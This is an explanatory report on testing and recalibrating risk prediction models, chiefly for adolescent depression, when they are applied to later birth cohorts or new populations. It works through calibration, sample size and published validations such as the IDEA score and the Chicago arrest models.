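The team should first write down whose risk it wants to predict, for which outcome and over what period. A convenient dataset often matches none of these exactly. Riley and colleagues give the example of UK Biobank, a large British health study that recruited only people aged 40 to 69, so testing a model on it can't show how accurate the model is in younger people.

The length of follow-up matters because a shorter one catches fewer cases. If a model predicts episodes over a year but the team follows people for only six months, the low count could hide a real rise in depression. A long prediction period also limits how recent the test can be. The score that Rocha and colleagues built predicts depression three years ahead, so a test in 2026 can only use people who answered the questions in 2023 or earlier.

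The test sample should resemble the people the service will see. Researchers should record the predictors the way staff will in practice, at the point when staff would use the score. The outcome has to be the one the model was trained to predict, measured the same way.

The team then codes each answer as the developers did and calculates everyone's predicted risk using the published constant and coefficients, unchanged. Refitting the model to the new data to see how the coefficients change can be informative, but it doesn't test the old model. If the developers never published the constant, nobody outside their team can calculate the risks.

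### Comparing predicted and observed totals

Suppose a team runs the invented four-predictor model from the first section on 1,000 young adults with the same mix of predictors as the training sample, and everyone's odds of depression have risen by the same factor. The model's average prediction is 8.1 percent, or 81 cases, but the team finds 132.

The observed-to-expected ratio is 132/81, or 1.63. A ratio of 1 would mean that the total was right. Its 95 percent interval comes from the sampling error of the observed rate:

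standard error = √(0.132 × 0.868 / 1,000) ÷ 0.081 = 0.132

Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives an interval from 1.37 to 1.89. The model clearly understates risk, but the number of cases could plausibly be anywhere from 37 to 89 percent higher than it predicts.

With 200 people and the same rates, the interval runs from 1.05, where the model hardly needs changing, to 2.21, where it misses more than half the cases.

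The calibration intercept expresses the same error in log odds. The team fits a logistic regression to the new outcomes, keeping each person's predicted log odds fixed and estimating only a constant to add to them. Zero would be ideal, and a positive constant means the model underestimates risk. Here the constant is 0.57, with an interval from 0.38 to 0.76.

### Slope, plot, ranking and overall error

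A model can predict the correct total number of cases while its individual predictions are too extreme. To check for this, the team fits a second regression that multiplies the predicted log odds by a coefficient and adds a constant. The coefficient is the calibration slope, and its ideal value is 1. Bedford, Redfern and colleagues (2024) explain in *Perioperative risk scores* that a model with a slope below 1 can give a risk near 100 percent to a group in which 75 percent have the outcome, and a risk near zero to a group in which 25 percent do.

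The slope also helps show what kind of change has occurred. The table below applies the old single-factor model from the previous section to that section's three invented populations, all with a prevalence of 13.2 percent.

| | Observed-to-expected ratio | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence shift | 1.58 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Predictor shift | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
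| Relation shift | 1.63 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.56 |

The ratio and the intercept are nearly the same after the prevalence shift as after the relation shift, but the slope differs. The AUROC falls after the relation shift because a smaller share of the cases have the factor, even though the order of the two groups is unchanged.

Riley and colleagues show with two real models why a team needs to check both the observed-to-expected ratio and the calibration slope. One model predicted death within 30 days of a heart attack. Tested on 38,642 patients, it predicted the total number of deaths almost exactly (a ratio of 1.01) but overstated the highest risks (a slope of 0.72). The other predicted the return of breast cancer within five years. Its slope was 1.10, close to ideal, but there were 27 percent more recurrences than it predicted.

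A calibration plot shows where on the scale such errors lie by plotting observed risk against predicted risk. A perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. Many researchers sort people into ten equal groups by predicted risk and plot one point for each group. For the heart attack model, nine of the ten points were at predicted risks below 20 percent, which left only one point in the higher range, where the model went wrong. Riley and colleagues recommend instead drawing a smooth curve through everyone's data, with a confidence band, and showing the distribution of predictions underneath.

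The plot also shows whether an error matters in practice. Most doctors would treat a heart attack patient with a 40 percent risk of death much like one with a 60 percent risk. Decisions are more likely to change between 5 and 10 percent, and the model was accurate in that range.

The four-predictor model has an AUROC of 0.65 in the new sample (interval about 0.59 to 0.70), the same as in its training sample. It therefore ranks people by risk as well as it did before, though its ranking was never very good.

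The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting an episode as 1 and no episode as 0. Lower scores are better. In the example the score is 0.113, and correcting the constant would lower it only to 0.110. Judging the model by this score alone might therefore lead someone to conclude that missing almost two fifths of the cases hardly matters.

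Brier scores from years with different prevalence aren't comparable either, because a rarer outcome gives lower scores even when the predictions are no better. The same model would have scored about 0.072 in its training sample, and nearly all of the increase since then comes from depression being more common.

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025) reviews 32 measures and recommends four things as essential to report: the AUROC, a calibration plot, a plot of predicted risks for people with and without the outcome, and a measure of usefulness for decisions such as net benefit. Net benefit counts the cases a service finds and subtracts a penalty for each false alarm:

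net benefit = (cases found − false alarms × t/(1 − t)) ÷ number of people

Here t is the risk at which the service acts. In the previous section's example of a clinic with a 15 percent threshold, corrected scores found 28 more cases per 1,000 people and produced about 123 more false alarms. Each false alarm counts as a loss of 0.15/0.85, or 0.176, of a case, so correcting the scores was equivalent to finding about 6 more cases per 1,000 people with no additional false alarms. The gain is modest, and a clinic with little spare capacity might reasonably prefer to raise its threshold.

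### Repeating the test by sex, age and birth year

The model in the previous section had a single new constant that made its total exactly right for people born in 1999. Tested on that cohort, it would have a ratio of 1.00 overall, but 1.12 for women and 0.82 for men. A team has to calculate the ratio, intercept and slope separately for each sex to find this difference.

But small samples give imprecise estimates. With 500 women and 500 men, the interval would run from about 0.89 to 1.35 for women and from 0.56 to 1.07 for men. Both intervals include 1, so a test on 1,000 people would probably miss a real error in each sex.

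A single survey can't separate age from birth year, so the team needs at least two. With surveys from 2021 and 2025, for example, the team can check whether the model's error stays with an age group or follows people born in the same years as they get older.

### How many cases are enough

The precision of a test depends mainly on the number of cases. The usual rule of thumb is at least 100 cases and preferably 200. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) derived this rule by repeatedly drawing samples from a large dataset and testing six published models on them. The table below shows how many people a test would need to meet the rule, using SAMHSA's latest rates for each group.

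| Outcome in the past year | Rate (%) | People needed for 100 cases | People needed for 200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressive episode, girls 12–17 (2022–2024) | 26.0 | 385 | 769 |
| Depressive episode, boys 12–17 (2022–2024) | 9.8 | 1,020 | 2,041 |
| Depressive episode, ages 18–25 (2025) | 14.2 | 704 | 1,408 |
| Suicide attempt, ages 12–17 (2025) | 2.9 | 3,448 | 6,897 |

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, regard the rule as only a starting point. They simulated 100 tests of a model that predicts whether patients in hospital with covid-19 will get worse. The model was perfectly calibrated by construction, and each test had 100 patients, about 43 of whom got worse. For patients with a predicted risk below 5 percent, the observed risk on the calibration curves ranged from about 0 to 30 percent. A team that ran only one of these tests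 could easily have concluded that the model was poorly calibrated when the errors were due to chance.

The recommended method is to decide how narrow each confidence interval should be and calculate the sample size from that. For the covid-19 model, an interval 0.3 wide for the calibration slope required 949 patients, including 408 cases, and the other measures required fewer. The calculation also uses the expected prevalence, the AUROC and the spread of the model's predictions. If the predictions lie close together, the slope is harder to estimate and the sample has to be larger.

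Depression models tend to have this problem. In the four-predictor example, a sample of 1,000 people gives a slope interval of about 0.67 to 1.33. Narrowing the interval to a width of 0.3 would take about 4,800 people, including about 640 cases. A few hundred people can therefore show that a model's predicted total is badly off, but testing whether changing the constant is enough takes thousands.

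These figures assume a simple random sample with no missing answers. Riley and colleagues suggest recruiting extra people to allow for missing answers, for example 999 to end up with 949. National surveys sample whole schools or neighbourhoods and weight the answers, which usually makes them less precise than a simple random sample of the same size. Anyone using an existing dataset can use its sample size to estimate how wide the confidence intervals will be before paying for access.

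### Tests that mislead

Many developers set aside a random part of their data to test the model on. This can reveal overfitting, where a model has learned chance patterns in its training sample. But if the data come from 2009, about 8 percent of young adults are depressed in both parts, so the ratio will be close to 1 whatever has happened since. Training on earlier years and testing on later ones is a better use of the same data. Developers in this field rarely test models on new people at all. Fairweather, Fraser and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models for longitudinal trajectories of depression and anxiety*, reviewed nine studies and found no externally validated model.

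Other teams do use new data but report only the AUROC. Van Calster and colleagues criticise researchers who declare a model validated because its AUROC exceeds 0.7 or 0.8, cut-offs with no scientific basis. The AUROC can also fall without any change in how risk factors relate to the outcome. In one study of 104 heart disease models, the median AUROC dropped from 0.76 to 0.64 on new patients, and about a third of the drop came from the new patients being more alike. A depression model built on adults of all ages may have a lower AUROC among people aged 18 to 25 simply because they differ less in age.

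A model can appear to fail because the questionnaire has changed. Suppose a model predicts an average risk of 13 percent for major depressive episodes. If a team tests it against the YRBS question on persistent sadness, to which 40 percent of students answered yes in 2023, the observed rate will be about three times the predicted rate. Keeping the same questionnaire but lowering its cut-off has a similar, smaller effect.

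Changes in how staff record the predictors also matter. Van Calster and colleagues describe 40 clinicians who asked women with ovarian tumours about hormone therapy. The share of patients recorded as using it ranged from about 0 to 20 percent across clinicians, partly because some asked more thoroughly. Answers about childhood maltreatment probably depend at least as much on who asks and how. Even an improvement in measurement can make a model less accurate, because the model was trained on the cruder answers.

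Clinic patients are easy to study, but they don't represent young people in general. Suppose half of the young adults with a depressive episode go to a clinic and 5 percent of the others do, regardless of their risk factors. Sixty percent of the clinic's patients would be depressed, and for any given set of answers, the odds of depression would be ten times as high there as in the general population. A model that is exactly right for the general population would have a calibration intercept of 2.3 in the clinic. If the team adjusted the model to fit the clinic and then used it in schools, a student with a 10 percent risk would get a prediction of 53 percent.

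Successful treatment produces the opposite error, making a well-calibrated model appear to predict too many episodes. Suppose the model expects 132 new episodes, 84 of them among people above a service's threshold, and the service prevents a third of those 84. The team then counts 104 episodes, for an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.79. If it lowered the predictions to match, some of the people who benefited would fall below the threshold and go without help the following year.

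The ratio is 0.67 above the threshold and 1 below it, which suggests that the help had an effect, because a general fall in depression would lower both. But this pattern wouldn't appear in a service that offers help to people at every level of risk, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the help. Data from before the service began using the score, or from places that don't use it, give a cleaner test. A model that detects a current episode largely avoids this problem if the assessment takes place before any treatment.

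Testing an old model only on 2021 data, when adolescent depression peaked, could also mislead by overstating how far off the model is today. Testing each available year separately shows whether an error is stable or temporary. Similarly, the covid-19 model performed well on 8,239 patients in London, but Riley and colleagues wanted a new test because vaccines had since arrived.

### What reporting and appraisal guidance covers

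Two sets of guidance help readers judge a published test. The first, *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), is a 27-item checklist of what researchers should report about any prediction model, whether it uses regression or machine learning. It replaces a 2015 version. Because the items cover only reporting, a study can follow all of them and still find that the model performs badly.

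According to the *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024), researchers should give the start and end dates of data collection and the end of follow-up. They should report at least discrimination and calibration, including calibration plots, with confidence intervals for the whole sample and for key groups such as each sex. They should also explain their sample size and describe any treatment given between the prediction and the outcome that could have changed the risk.

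Researchers who test an existing model should also list differences in setting, eligibility, outcome and predictors between its training data and their own. They should compare how common the outcome and the important predictors are in the two datasets, preferably in a table. For a depression model, this comparison would show whether depression had become more common and whether its risk factors had too.

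The second, PROBAST+AI (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), is a tool for judging whether a study's results are trustworthy. It has 18 questions for studies that test a model. These cover, among other things, whether the sample was representative and large enough, whether the researchers measured the outcome in the same way for everyone, and whether they evaluated calibration.

Moons and colleagues distinguish bias, a systematic error in measured performance, from imprecision, which comes from a small sample. A test on 200 randomly chosen students is imprecise but may be unbiased, while a test on a million clinic visits can give a very precise estimate that is wrong for students in general.

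None of the 18 questions is about the age of the data or the participants' birth years. An assessor may even rate a study with no external test as having a low risk of bias, if the developers used a large dataset and tested the model on parts of it. A study that built a model on a very large sample from 2009 could get that rating.

PROBAST+AI rates applicability separately from risk of bias. Applicability covers whether the participants, predictors and outcome match the assessor's intended use, so the assessor has to catch a difference between cohorts there. Someone choosing a model for today's 18-year-olds can rate an excellent study of people born in 1990 as low for risk of bias and high for concern about applicability.

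## What happened when models were applied to later or different groups

Fairweather and colleagues found that researchers seldom test a depression model on anyone outside the study that produced it. In *Assessing a prediction model for depression risk using an early adolescent sample*, Xu, MacSweeney and colleagues (2024) compare four models of adolescent depression. Nobody had tested the model with the highest AUROC (0.77 to 0.90) on new people. Two others had AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.72 on new samples.

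A clean test of cohort bias would compare groups born in different years but living in the same place and asked the same questions at the same ages. None of the tests of depression models described below does this, and the best example concerns arrests. In young people's mental health, the nearest equivalent is the suicide attempt score that Ma and colleagues tracked through a US school survey from 2015 to 2023.

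### The IDEA score in eight other groups

The depression model with the most external tests is now called the IDEA score (Identifying Depression Early in Adolescence). Rocha and colleagues built it in Pelotas, using data on 2,192 people born in 1993, of whom 69 (3.1 percent) had depression at 18 or 19. Seven versions of the model had AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.79. The team chose a penalised logistic regression with an AUROC of 0.78. The penalty pulls the coefficients towards zero so that the model fits fewer chance patterns.

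They then applied the score to two existing studies, one of people from Dunedin, New Zealand, and the other, E-Risk, of twins from England and Wales. Two later tests were in poorer countries. *Predicting the risk of depression among adolescents in Nepal* (Brathwaite, Rocha and colleagues, 2020) studied former child soldiers and civilians of the same age. *Predicting the risk of future depression among school-attending adolescents in Nigeria* (Brathwaite, Rocha and colleagues, 2020) studied secondary school students in Lagos. Another test used a second Brazilian sample, which included many children from families with mental illness. Xu and colleagues studied American children aged 9 to 11.

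The table lists these groups by birth year. Some birth years are calculated from ages at the time of the survey. A positive calibration intercept means the score underestimated risk.

| Group | Born | Depressed at follow-up (%) | How depression was measured | AUROC | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunedin, New Zealand | 1972–73 | 16.8 | Interview, past 12 months | 0.63 | 2.26 |
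| Nepal | about 1989–94 | 19.8 | Questionnaire, past week | 0.73 | 2.24 or 2.44 |
| Pelotas, Brazil (training sample) | 1993 | 3.1 | Interview, past 2 weeks | 0.78 | 0 |
| E-Risk, England and Wales | 1994–95 | 17.7 | Interview, past 12 months | 0.59 | 2.37 |
| Second Brazilian sample | about 1997–2006 | about 11 | Interview, past month | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Lagos, Nigeria | about 2000–02 | 11.8 | Questionnaire, past 2 weeks | 0.62 | 1.96 |
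| United States, children | about 2005–09 | 0.8 | Questionnaire, new episode within 2 years | 0.61 | about −1.1 |

The errors do not follow year of birth. The Dunedin participants were born two decades before the Pelotas participants and the British twins a year or two after them, yet the score underestimated risk in Dunedin and among the twins by nearly the same amount. It was also least accurate at ranking risk among the twins, although they were born closest in time to the training sample. Something other than birth cohort must explain most of the error.

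### Why the score ranked people less well

The AUROC fell from 0.78 in Pelotas to 0.59 in Britain for several reasons. The model was developed with only 69 cases and partly fitted chance patterns in the Pelotas data. Resampling to correct for this gave an estimated AUROC of 0.71 there. The British twins also had a different mix of risk factors, and there were no data on their family relationships. Rocha and colleagues calculated that even if every coefficient had been exactly right for the twins, the AUROC would have been 0.66. The remaining fall to 0.59 suggests that the risk factors related to depression differently in the two groups. The corresponding AUROCs for Dunedin are 0.78, 0.71, 0.68 and 0.63.

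The British study had no assessment at 15, so the team used answers from age 12. Even with new coefficients fitted to the British data, these answers predicted depression at 18 poorly, with an AUROC of 0.62.

Xu and colleagues also cite a test in the Great Smoky Mountains Study, an American cohort. About 3.1 percent of that group had depression, the same as in Pelotas, but the AUROC was 0.63. So a score can rank people much less accurately in a new group even when depression is equally common there.

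Published counts make it possible to check how much the score adds to knowing a person's sex. For a yes-or-no predictor, the AUROC is

(1 + share of cases with the predictor − share of non-cases with it) ÷ 2

In both Nepal and the American sample, ranking people by sex alone identified depression about as well as the score did. In Nepal, 18 of the 25 people with depression were women, compared with about 25 of the 101 without it. Sex alone gives an AUROC of 0.74 there, compared with 0.73 for the score. Among the American children, girls made up 69 percent of cases and 47 percent of the others, and sex alone and the score both had an AUROC of 0.61.

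### Why it predicted too few cases

A calibration intercept of 2.37 in Britain means that the score predicted an average risk of about 2 percent, while 17.7 percent of the twins had depression. Much of this gap probably comes from how the studies counted cases. The Pelotas study counted people who were depressed in the two weeks before the interview, while the British and New Zealand studies counted anyone who had been depressed in the past 12 months.

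How much the time window matters depends on how long episodes last. For a rough calculation, suppose new episodes begin at a steady rate, last 12 weeks on average and never occur twice in a year in the same person. The number of people depressed at some time in a year is then (12 + 52)/12, or 5.3, times the number depressed at any one moment. The 3.1 percent in Pelotas would correspond to 16.5 percent over a year, close to the rates in Britain and New Zealand. If episodes last 26 weeks on average, the yearly figure is 9.3 percent, and the time window explains less than half of the gap.

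The risk factors made the error larger. The difference between 3.1 and 17.7 percent is 1.9 in log odds, so correcting for prevalence alone would have left the score's predictions about 0.5 too low. This remaining gap arose because the score predicted fewer cases in Britain than in Brazil. In Pelotas, 51 percent of adolescents had failed at school, defined as having repeated a year, compared with 18.5 percent of the British twins and 11 percent in Dunedin. Repeating a year is much less common in some school systems than in others, so it is unlikely to indicate the same level of risk everywhere.

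The studies also differed in whom they counted as never having been depressed. According to Rocha and colleagues' flowcharts, screening for earlier depression removed 26 percent of the available participants in Pelotas and 22 percent in Britain, but only 5 percent in Dunedin. The Dunedin sample probably included more people with past symptoms, who are more likely to become depressed again.

The rate in Nepal is the hardest to interpret. Brathwaite and colleagues counted people as depressed if they scored 14 or more on a questionnaire with a specificity of 0.81 in Nepal. At that specificity, 19 percent of a group with no depression would test positive, and 19.8 percent of the participants did. False positives should be less common in this group because everyone had tested negative twice before, but many of the 25 cases may still not have been depressed. Raising the score's constant to match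 this rate could therefore make the predicted risks too high. The AUROC is also uncertain because there were only 126 participants, and its interval runs from 0.62 to 0.83.

The rate of depression was nearly four times as high in the Nigerian sample as in Pelotas. Both rates covered a two-week window, and the Nigerian participants were born seven to nine years later. But the Nigerian students filled in a questionnaire on their own, while psychologists interviewed the Brazilians. Brathwaite and colleagues also had data for only 7 of the 11 predictors. After they corrected the model's constant, the score still overstated risk for students it gave a 20 to 40 percent chance of depression. The calibration slope was 0.64, so the predictions were too extreme.

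### Two later groups in Brazil

The second Brazilian sample came from the same country as the Pelotas group, but most of its 1,442 participants were born several years later. About 11 percent had depression at a mean age of nearly 18. The calibration intercept was 0.77, so the actual odds of depression were about twice the predicted odds. This error was much smaller than those in Britain, New Zealand and Nigeria.

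Some of the remaining error could be a cohort effect, but two features of the study would also raise the rate of depression. It recruited more than half of its children because their families had a high load of mental illness, and it counted depression over a month instead of two weeks. Most of the risk factors were also more common than in Pelotas, which raised the score's predictions and accounted for part of the difference.

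The only test designed to use all 11 original questions took place in Porto Alegre, a larger city in the same Brazilian state as Pelotas. Piccin, Buchweitz and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the incidence of depression in adolescence using a sociodemographic risk score*, screened 7,720 students aged 14 to 16 in 2018 and 2019. They recruited 50 from the lowest fifth of scores and 50 from the highest tenth, all without a history of depression and with few current symptoms. Nearly three years later, psychiatrists interviewed 88 of them again without knowing which group each person belonged to.

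| Group | Average predicted risk (%) | Developed depression | Observed risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low score | 1.3 | 5 of 43 | 12 |
| High score | 8.0 | 14 of 45 | 31 |

The high-scoring group had 2.7 times the risk of the lower-scoring group (interval 1.05 to 6.8), but the score had predicted a sixfold difference. Sex does not explain the observed difference, because the team chose equal numbers of boys and girls for each group. On the log odds scale, the observed gap was about 65 percent of the predicted one, similar to the calibration slopes in Nigeria (0.64) and Britain (0.58).

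Both predicted risks were also far too low. Piccin and colleagues suggest that cohort effects may be one reason, since their participants belonged to a generation with rising depression and lived through the pandemic during follow-up. They also mention the size of the city. The difference in how depression was defined seems at least as important. Their interviews covered any depressive disorder since the first visit, whereas the score was trained to predict depression in a single two-week window. Counting every episode over 32 months would give a much higher rate even in people born in 1993.

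To settle this, researchers would need to ask the Porto Alegre participants the original question, whether they were depressed in the past two weeks, and compare the answers with the predictions. Recruiting only from the extremes of the score would still leave out the middle 70 percent of adolescents, where a service would probably set its threshold.

### American children, for whom the score predicted too many cases

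In the American test, the score made the opposite error and predicted too many cases. Xu and colleagues applied it to 7,709 children aged 9 to 11, of whom 58 (0.75 percent) had new depression two years later. Their reported calibration intercept of −2.28 isn't comparable with the other figures in the table, probably because they estimated it together with the slope. Resetting the constant to match the new data should have brought the intercept to zero, but it was still −1.49. Their figures imply that the constant had to fall by about 1.1, so the score had predicted roughly three times as many cases as occurred.

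The low rate of depression in this study does not show that these children belonged to a less depressed generation. In the NSDUH household survey, 6.7 percent of Americans aged 12 and 13 had a major depressive episode in 2017, about nine times the rate in this study, which took place in the same country at a similar time. The children in the study were slightly younger, and it excluded those with earlier depression, but the way it measured depression must also explain part of the gap. Only three children counted as new cases according to both their own answers and their parents'.

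Some risk factors also didn't fit children this young. Poor relationships with the main caregiver and family conflict were most strongly associated with new depression. School disengagement, fights, running away and trying alcohol or drugs had no detectable association with it, though 58 cases are too few to rule one out. Refitting raised the AUROC from 0.61 to 0.76, but Xu and colleagues calculated the 0.76 on the same children they had used for refitting, so the refitted model would probably do less well on others.

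These eight tests are good evidence that a depression score can fail badly in a new place, but weak evidence about how its performance changes over time. A hospital in Pelotas would learn more about cohort bias than all eight tests together if it asked its 15-year-olds the original questions today and interviewed them three years later about their symptoms over the past two weeks.

### A model that kept its calibration

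A model can keep its calibration in a new sample. *Developing and validating a prediction model of adolescent major depressive disorder* describes a model for adolescents whose parents have had depression. Its developers fitted it to 337 adolescents and tested it on another 1,384 from families at similar risk, following both groups for two to three years. The AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.72, but the calibration slope was 0.85 and the intercept was 0.011, so the predicted total number of cases was almost exactly right.

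The two samples probably had similar baseline risks because every participant had a depressed parent, whereas IDEA's tests mixed general populations, children from families with mental illness and survivors of a civil war. A model restricted to a well-defined group may transfer more easily, but the restriction would not protect it if depression became more common within that group. The model also performed much better than a simple screen for depressive symptoms, which had an AUROC of 0.54 for the same adolescents.

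### College students from 2022 to 2025

The largest study of whether mental health predictions stay accurate over time found almost no deterioration. *Temporal Validation of Machine Learning Models Utilized for Mental Health Prediction* (Tuleutayeva, Myrzakerimova and colleagues, 2026) used three years of the Healthy Minds Study, an annual web survey of American college students. Of the 265,870 respondents, 234,544 had usable answers. The models used six predictors, including loneliness, age, worry about food and a scale of psychological well-being, to predict whether a student had at least moderate symptoms of depression or anxiety. The average AUROC was 0.80.

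To measure the effect of time, the team trained models on data from one year and tested them on the others. The main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of its positive results that are correct. The score was 0.724 in the training year and 0.711 in other years, a 1.8 percent drop.

Even this small drop may not be real. The 0.724 seems to come from testing a model on the same students it was trained on, which inflates any model's score. When the team tested on a held-out fifth of each year's students, the F1 score averaged 0.708, about the same as for other years. So the models probably ranked and classified students from another year as accurately as new students from their own.

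Tuleutayeva and colleagues did not measure calibration. They suggest that the models stayed well calibrated because the F1 score and AUROC held up while the share of students with symptoms fell from 49.5 to 45.2 percent, but neither measure can show this. If the predictors had not changed, a model fitted to the first year would have predicted about 110 cases for every 100 that occurred in the third. The actual error was probably a little smaller because reported well-being improved slightly and loneliness declined, and both changes would lower the predictions.

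There are also good reasons not to apply this result to the 2010s. All three surveys took place after the peak, when symptoms were slowly declining. The fall from 49.5 to 45.2 percent is a change of 0.17 in log odds, less than a third the size of the rise among Americans aged 18 to 25 between 2009 and 2017. A 20-year-old in the first survey was also born only two years before a 20-year-old in the last, which leaves very little time for a cohort difference to appear.

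The choice of predictors probably helped too. The well-being scale, which asks about purpose, relationships and engagement in life, accounted for 54 percent of the random forest's total predictive importance. Students answered it in the same survey as the depression questions. A model like this mostly detects students' current state, so its predictions partly follow changes in prevalence.

Usually 15 to 30 percent of invited students answer the survey. If the kinds of students who answer changed from year to year, the comparison would mix the effect of that change with any real difference between years.

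### Suicide models in health records

Models that use hospital records are affected by changes in how hospitals work as well as in who becomes ill. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) measured how quickly the performance of suicide risk models declined at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Boston. The patients all had a mental health diagnosis but were not selected for being young. For each patient, the researchers picked a random visit and checked the records for a suicide attempt in the following year. The predictors were 103 counts of diagnoses, medicines, procedures and laboratory tests from the year before the visit, plus age, gender and race.

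They fitted models for every year from 2010 to 2020 and tested them on patients from later years. To measure ageing, they compared an old model with a new one on the same patients:

loss = (AUROC of new model − AUROC of old model) ÷ (AUROC of new model − 0.5)

The gap between the new and old models' AUROCs, divided by the new model's margin over 0.5 (chance), is the share of useful ranking ability the old model has lost. If the new model has an AUROC of 0.80 and the old one has 0.77, the loss is 0.03 / 0.30, or 10 percent.

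A model trained on all records up to a given year lost an average of 5.1 percent of its AUROC above 0.5 (chance) after two years and 12.1 percent after eight. A model trained on one year alone lost more than 17 percent after eight years. If both started at an AUROC of 0.80, the first would fall to about 0.76 after eight years and the second to less than 0.75. A hospital that kept using the old model would still have separated patients far better than chance, though less well than at first.

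Some of the decline came from a sudden change in October 2015, when US hospitals switched to the ICD-10 diagnostic codes. The researchers tested models on patients from 2020. A model trained on all records through 2019 had an AUROC of 0.89, while one trained on records through 2015, which included only three months of ICD-10 codes, had 0.82. The researchers had grouped related codes from both systems under common headings, but this evidently did not remove the problem. Codes for suicidal thoughts were among the ten most influential predictors, and new coding instructions had made those codes far more common from late 2016.

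The study can't show whether the predicted probabilities stayed accurate. To save computing time, the researchers included every patient who attempted suicide and 20 others for each of them. Cases therefore made up about 4.8 percent of every year's sample, whether attempts were becoming more or less frequent in the hospitals. This design is sensible for comparing how well models rank patients by risk, but it removes the change in prevalence that would make an old model's probabilities inaccurate.

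The researchers also tested models from Boston on patients at Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina. After two years, a model trained on a single year of data had lost 11.5 percent of its useful ranking ability compared with a newly trained Boston model. The paper proposes training models to handle mixtures of past conditions so that their performance declines more slowly. This method reduced the two-year loss to about 2.6 percent in both places.

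### Arrest predictions for two Chicago birth cohorts

The study by Montana and colleagues comes closest to the ideal test. They fitted models to people born from 1979 to 1988, then applied them to people born in the mid-1990s. The models predicted whether someone would be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24. The 1,057 participants came from a long-running study of Chicago children, and researchers used nearly the same kinds of predictors, measured at nearly the same ages, for both cohorts.

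The team checked calibration by fitting a line through zero, with predicted probability on one axis and actual arrests on the other. For the older cohort, the line had a slope of 0.97, close to the ideal of 1. For the younger cohort it was 0.53. A group to whom the model gave a 40 percent risk of arrest therefore had an actual rate of about 21 percent, and the model overstated risk by 89 percent. (This slope uses probabilities, so it is not the same as the calibration slope, which uses log odds.)

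Adding information helped only partly. The first model used six well-known risk factors, including sex, family poverty and self-control. A second model with 35 predictors overstated risk by 56 percent. When the team added whether a person had been arrested at 17 or 18 and predicted arrests from 19 to 24, the errors were about 67 percent for the smaller model and 35 percent for the larger one. Adding more detail about the neighbourhoods where people grew up made no difference, and neither did leaving out drug arrests, which depend heavily on police priorities.

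The models also overstated risk within each racial or ethnic group and among people with very low self-control. So the error did not come only from a drop in arrests among people already at low risk.

Refitting the smaller model to the younger cohort showed which relations had changed. These are some of the coefficients:

| Predictor | Born 1979–88 | Born in the mid-1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.65 | 0.62 |
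| Low self-control | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Family poverty | 0.21 | −0.11 |
| Single caregiver | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| Caregiver a first-generation immigrant | −0.50 | 0.45 |

The coefficients for sex and self-control barely changed. Those for having a single caregiver and having an immigrant caregiver changed by more than chance would easily explain, and the one for an immigrant caregiver changed sign. The evidence that the poverty coefficient changed is weaker. Updating only the model's constant would still have given children of immigrants lower predicted risks than other children, although their risk was higher in the younger cohort.

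The ranking also got worse. The smaller model's AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.67, and the larger model's fell from 0.73 to 0.71. The team also compared which young people the old models and models trained on the younger cohort each placed in the top quarter of risk. On average, only 53 percent of the people in one top quarter were also in the other, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. Models with similar AUROCs can therefore identify quite different people as high-risk.

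Some of that disagreement is probably noise. Montana and colleagues checked this by comparing different types of model within the older cohort, and found overlaps of 65 to 98 percent, but those models had learned from the same people. Models trained on two small samples from one cohort would also disagree. Splitting the older cohort in half, training a model on each half and comparing their top quarters would show how much of the disagreement is noise. The calibration error is much larger and doesn't depend on this comparison, so it is the more secure finding.

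### What carries over to depression

The same mechanism should make old depression models err in the opposite direction, by predicting too few cases. Arrests fell, and the Chicago model predicted about twice as many cases as occurred. A model fitted to Americans aged 18 to 25 in 2009 would have predicted one case in 2017 for about every 1.6 that occurred, if its predictors had stayed the same. These errors are similar in size, so the Chicago result is a useful warning, although no study has followed a depression model in the same way.

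Montana and colleagues point out that many of Chicago's arrest trends have since levelled off or reversed, as the rise in depression has, so whether a model overestimates or underestimates risk depends on which years its training data came from.

Predictors that stayed stable for arrest may not stay stable for depression. Being male raised the risk of arrest by nearly the same amount in both cohorts, but the coefficient for being female in predicting depression seems to have risen considerably between the 1982 and 1999 birth cohorts.

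Past behaviour looks more promising as a predictor. Including recent arrests reduced error by about a quarter in the smaller Chicago model and by more than a third in the larger one. Keyes and colleagues also found that the link between earlier and later symptoms was stable across birth cohorts, so a model that includes earlier depression may lose accuracy more slowly than one based only on family and school. The IDEA score can't use earlier depression as a predictor, because it covers only people who haven't had it.

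Arrests and depression diagnoses are also both imperfect outcomes, because they depend partly on the behaviour of police and doctors. Earlier work on the Chicago data, which Montana and colleagues cite, found that changes in young people's behaviour and changes in policing contributed about equally to the difference in arrests. Recalibrating a depression model to recent diagnoses may likewise adjust it partly to doctors' habits.

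## Repairing the model

A team that has tested an old model on young people today has to decide how much of it to change. Larger changes require more new cases to estimate, so a team with few cases may do better with a crude repair than a thorough one.

### Repairs that use new outcomes

In the table below, L is the log odds that the old model calculates for a person from its original constant and coefficients. The team estimates a, b and c from recent data on people whose outcomes it knows.

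| Repair | New log odds | Can it change the ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the model alone | L | No |
| Intercept recalibration | a + L | No |
| New intercept and slope | a + b × L | No, if b is positive |
| Separate constants by sex | a + c × female + L | Yes |
| Refitting with coefficients pulled towards the old ones | New constant + adjusted coefficients × predictors | Yes |
| Full refitting | New constant + new coefficients × predictors | Yes |
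| Adding a predictor | a + L + c × new predictor | Yes |

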